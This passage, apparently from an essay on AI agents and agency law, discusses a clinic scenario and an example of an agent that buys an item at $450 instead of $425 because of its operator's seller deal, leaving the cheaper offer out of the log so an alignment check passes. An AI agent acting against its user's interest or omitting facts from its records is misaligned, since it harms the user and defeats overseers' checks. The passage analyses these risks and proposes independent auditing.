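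LaCroix concludes that better engineering can't settle such conflicts by itself, because someone has to decide whose objections matter. Institutions therefore need ways for affected people to contest how a system works. At the clinic, this could mean that the agent has to get the colleague's agreement before it books a flight that relies on her. That doesn't make her a principal, but it means Dana's representation has to account for her time.

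The company that runs the agent may have interests of its own. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, the requirement in agency law to act for the principal's benefit. The rule exists partly because no principal can write down every conflict of interest in advance.

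An alignment check against a $500 limit would approve both purchases. To catch the problem, the check would have to compare the purchase with the alternatives as well as with the user's record, so the agent would have to log every offer it found. But a company with a deal to protect could leave the $425 offer out of the log. Dana would be safer if someone with no stake in the sale ran the check and occasionally searched for the item themselves.
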